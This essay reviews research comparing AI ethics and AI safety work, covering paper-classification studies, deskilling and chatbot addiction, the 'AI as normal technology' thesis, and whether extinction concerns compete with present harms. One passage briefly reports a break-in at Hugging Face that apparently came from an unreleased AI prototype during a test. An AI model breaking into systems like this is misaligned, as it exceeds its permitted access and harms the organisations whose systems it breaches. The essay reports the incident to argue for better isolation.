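In 2023, an interviewer asked the physicist Max Tegmark about dangers such as biometric surveillance, and he replied that the other issues stop mattering once everyone is extinct. Silva and Oduro quote this as an example of reasoning in which discrimination can never come first, however many people it hurts. They argue that racism against Black people has been catastrophic by any fair measure, and that anyone who separates "catastrophe" from "bias" is deciding whose suffering counts. Such harm can be shown without a forecast, because a health-care algorithm has already referred too few Black patients for care.

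To find out whether safety researchers study these harms, Silva and Oduro analysed 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Four conferences cover machine learning, three language processing and three AI ethics. They used a language model to sort the papers, based on their titles and abstracts, into safety, ethics, reliability and general research. A more detailed second pass removed papers in which safety or ethics was only a minor topic.

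| Measure | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Number in 2020 | 34 | 318 |
| Number in 2025 | 1,282 | 1,213 |
| Share of all papers in 2025 | 6.4% | 6.0% |
| Abstract mentions harm to people or social groups | 11% | 78% |
| Uses automated scores as evidence | 94% | 69% |
| Includes a study of people | 1% | 11% |
| Audits a system | 0.4% | 5% |

Safety accounted for only 0.5% of the papers in 2020, but it overtook ethics in 2025. Of the 2,182 safety papers from all six years, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. Most worryingly, several papers found that safeguards such as toxicity filters, hate-speech detectors or alignment training harmed some users, especially speakers of African American English. These papers presented the harm as an ethics problem, so an engineer who read only safety papers might never learn about it.

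These figures are good evidence that the two fields study different things, but weaker evidence that safety is crowding ethics out. The number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled, and by Silva and Oduro's counts their share of all papers rose from 4.6% to 6.0%. At the seven conferences on machine learning and language, the share of ethics papers did fall, to 4.2% by 2025. But catastrophic risks don't dominate those conferences, since only 28 safety papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about controlling AI, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk.

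The definitions also explain part of the gap between 11% and 78%. Silva and Oduro defined ethics as research on harms to people and groups, and specified in their instructions that catastrophic risk alone did not count as a social harm. A paper on preventing an engineered pandemic could therefore count as one that doesn't mention harm to people. Silva and Oduro acknowledge a similar problem with race, because their rules usually put bias in language models under ethics, so they also recorded the vocabulary of each abstract, whatever its category. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only three described racial harm in the language of safety, a result that is harder to attribute to the definitions.

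Classifying abstracts with a language model has other limits. An author may discuss discrimination for several pages without mentioning it in the abstract. Silva and Oduro ran a second model on samples of the papers, and the two models agreed on 98% of decisions about whether a paper belonged to safety or ethics, but on only 85% of decisions about whether the subject was more than a side note. Most papers passed that second test, so the models would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was only 0.46 for these decisions, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

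One author then judged the 131 disagreements from the abstracts and agreed with the study's main model in 73% of them. Nobody checked for cases where both models made the same mistake. The definition of safety probably matters more than these errors, though. *Mind the Gap!* defined safety more broadly than Silva and Oduro did, and their model put only 27% of the papers that *Mind the Gap!* counted as safety under safety, compared with 81% of its ethics papers under ethics.

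### Deskilling and addiction

More than a billion people use generative AI, so a small harm to each user could add up to a large one. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) argues that developers and technical researchers overlook two such harms, deskilling and addiction. Deskilling is the gradual loss of an ability that people stop practising because AI does the work. Addiction means that people can't control their chatbot use and continue despite serious consequences.

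Chalkidis and Søgaard cite a study in which doctors performed colonoscopies less well without AI after getting used to working with it. In an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 novice programmers, those who had AI help understood the code less well and were not significantly faster. Fang and colleagues followed nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users for four weeks and found that the heaviest users were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. This could mean that chatbots make people lonely or that lonely people use them more. Chalkidis and Søgaard accept that most of the research has this problem, since it relies on self-reports from a single moment and often on unusual groups.

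To measure how much attention these harms receive, they searched the technical reports and similar documents from 2022 to 2025 on seven families of AI models, including GPT, Gemini and Claude. Their keywords included "deskill", "offload", "addiction" and "over-reliance", and they checked by hand whether each match had the relevant meaning. Developers regularly discussed toxic content, discrimination, weapons and factual errors, but wrote little about deskilling and addiction.

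Chalkidis and Søgaard then searched titles and abstracts from the leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. In 2025, ten of about 18,000 papers dealt with threats to users' thinking or mental health. Over the four years, they found two papers on addiction and none on deskilling.

There were too many papers to check by hand, and a keyword search would miss an abstract about students who "stop thinking for themselves". But even if the search missed nine papers out of ten, the true figure for 2025 would be only about 100 papers, or 0.6%. These conferences are mainly for people who build AI, while much of the research that Chalkidis and Søgaard cite comes from medical journals and conferences on how people use computers. So the research exists but may not reach the engineers who could act on it.

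Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest several reasons why dependence on chatbots gets less attention than discrimination and illegal or toxic content. Laws already push companies to deal with discrimination and illegal content. Dependence is also harder to notice than a toxic answer because it develops over many conversations. And companies have little reason to tell customers to use their products less. Chalkidis and Søgaard propose having chatbots ask questions that make users think, and enforcing time limits for the users most at risk. They point out that one developer already lets some models end a conversation to protect the model's own possible welfare, while users have no comparable protection.

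A defender of AGI research could accept all of this. Adding time limits to a chatbot wouldn't require moving anyone from research on loss of control. The two concerns also overlap, because people who have lost the ability to check an AI's work will be worse at noticing when a more capable system goes wrong. Chalkidis and Søgaard make a good case that technical researchers neglect deskilling and addiction, but they don't compare the size of these harms with others, so they haven't shown that either should come before AGI risk.

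### AI as "normal technology"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question the idea of AGI risk more directly in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They also call electricity and the internet normal technologies, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they think this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species that may become superintelligent and act on its own.

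Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on how slowly technologies spread. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people decide to adopt the products, and industries then reorganise around them. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen. An AI model might learn to read X-rays well this year, for example, but a company would still have to build a product, satisfy regulators and persuade hospitals to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform society over decades, which would give people and institutions time to adapt.

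Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prioritise reducing uncertainty about AI and building resilience, their general approach to catastrophic risks. To reduce uncertainty, governments would fund research into how people actually use and misuse AI. To build resilience, they would fund defences that work regardless of who built the model, such as better fraud filters, faster repair of software flaws and early warning of epidemics. Narayanan and Kapoor have less faith in making the models themselves safe. One essay they list in *At a glance* compares a model that nobody can misuse to a computer that nobody can use for bad things. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they would make developers and the companies that deploy AI mainly responsible for preventing accidents.

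Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would do harm if AI turned out to be a normal technology. For instance, a law that let only three companies build powerful models might make a rogue system less likely, but it would also give those companies enormous power. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, points out that this argument doesn't extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes and lost jobs. Narayanan told Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, that existential threats are a valid worry and that he is glad people study them.

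Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, is much more dismissive. In an interview with Mounk, *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, he calls the existential risk from AI "made-up" and likens it to an alien invasion. The comparison is poor because, unlike an alien invasion, more capable AI is something companies are spending vast sums to build.

Some critics of Narayanan and Kapoor object mainly to the word "normal". The post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* argues that the word is wrong if AI will be able to replace people in much of their work within a few decades. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) partly concedes this, saying that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (oliviahelens, 2026) suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like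 it to be true. Even if that is so, it doesn't show that the essay is mistaken.

A stronger objection is that slow adoption protects people from some dangers more than others. A hospital has to trust an AI system before using it, as do its regulators, insurers and staff, while a terrorist needs only one model that works. Slow adoption is therefore a good reason to expect that jobs won't disappear suddenly, but a much weaker reason to worry less about biological weapons or cyberattacks.

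The break-in at Hugging Face also casts doubt on the claim in Narayanan and Kapoor's guide that AI's benefits and risks are realised when people deploy it. The break-in came mostly from an unreleased prototype and happened during a test. They could fairly reply that better isolation, an ordinary engineering measure, might have prevented it. Even so, the time a technology takes to spread does not protect against accidents in the laboratory.

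Narayanan still defended the framework after the advances of early 2026. That July, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told machine-learning researchers that it holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI beginning to improve itself. He thinks people should take that possibility seriously, but that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He made his case again in October on a podcast, *Intelligence Isn’t Power*, which Klein (2026) introduced by asking whether AI is an "alien mind" or something more normal.

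The exception is large because many of the people most worried about AGI expect that discontinuity. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in August, based on two case studies, that AI agents couldn't yet do open-ended AI research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues also reported that agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but that the original authors rejected both results. But by November, METR was reporting rapid improvement in the abilities that matter for AI research. If self-improving AI is a real possibility within a few years, governments have a reason to prepare for it under Narayanan's own exception. The resilience measures would be useful whether or not it happens.

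### Do the concerns compete?

Worry about extinction could reduce public concern about present harms, or it could draw money and researchers away from studying those harms. There is much better evidence about the first effect than the second.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in total. Some participants saw headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others saw headlines about its immediate effects on society or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms. Participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

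This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that frightening stories about the future make people forget present problems. It doesn't show what years of news coverage would do, or how politicians respond. Survey respondents can worry about every risk at once, but a parliament with time for only one AI bill has to choose which risks to address.

AI safety research has often been less about extinction than the public argument suggests. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers on AI safety, most of them peer-reviewed. The most common danger, in 110 papers, was noisy or unusual data, such as a corrupted image that an AI misreads. Inadequate monitoring of AI systems came next with 72. Undesirable behaviour, the category that includes the few papers on existential risk, came last with 20. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh worry that equating AI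 safety with preventing extinction could put off researchers with other motives and turn people who doubt the predictions of extinction against safety measures in general.

Their search terms included words beginning with "robust", which made a broad result likely. Silva and Oduro would class much of this work as reliability instead of safety. The search also ended in November 2023 and left out most preprints and all the online forums where people discuss AGI. The results are good evidence that "safety" has long included ordinary engineering, but they provide little information about what specialists in AGI risk do now.

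The same two researchers later examined how often the fields engage with each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 1,775 papers from two ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers. A language model scored nearly all of them from 1 to 4 on how seriously they engaged with the other field and how far they combined the concerns of both. These scores gave four groups:

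| Way of dealing with the other field | Papers |
|---|---|
| Disengagement, with little or no discussion of it | 95.4% of the total |
| Coexistence, with both sets of concerns side by side but little discussion of the tensions | 72 |
| Critical bridging, with joint work that faces the disagreements | 59 |
| Radical confrontation, with an attempt to discredit the other side | 32 |

Only 1.5% of ethics papers were confrontational, and the rate among safety papers was about a quarter of that. The open hostility between some prominent figures is therefore not typical of published research. The 95.4% isn't evidence of a deliberate boycott, since someone writing about corrupted images has no particular reason to discuss labour rights.

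The exact numbers in the smaller groups are uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers themselves, and their initial agreement with the model was modest, with kappas of 0.48 and 0.38 on the two scales. These rose to 0.68 and 0.62 only after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores. But 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never referred to the other field, so correcting scoring errors would probably not change the overall finding.

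Both fields study opaque models, misleading benchmarks and weak governance, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh propose more joint work on such problems. They suggest, for example, studying how safeguards from the two fields interfere with each other. This would be useful for cases like the toxicity filters that harm speakers of African American English. A safety team could address both problems by testing a filter on several dialects before release.

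There is much less evidence about money and researchers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not study funding, although they think it may be a main cause of the most hostile papers. Chalkidis and Søgaard suspect that companies steer academic research towards their own interests, but say this explanation needs further study. Silva and Oduro's counts show that ethics research kept growing, but not how fast it would have grown without the boom in safety.

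Measuring the competition would require knowing what funders and researchers would otherwise have done. If a foundation gives $10 million to a new centre for AGI safety, research on discrimination loses that money only if the foundation would otherwise have spent it there, for example on a programme to audit hiring software, rather than on something unrelated such as malaria. Competition for people may be harder to avoid, since a new donor can add money quickly but an experienced researcher can't work full time in both fields.
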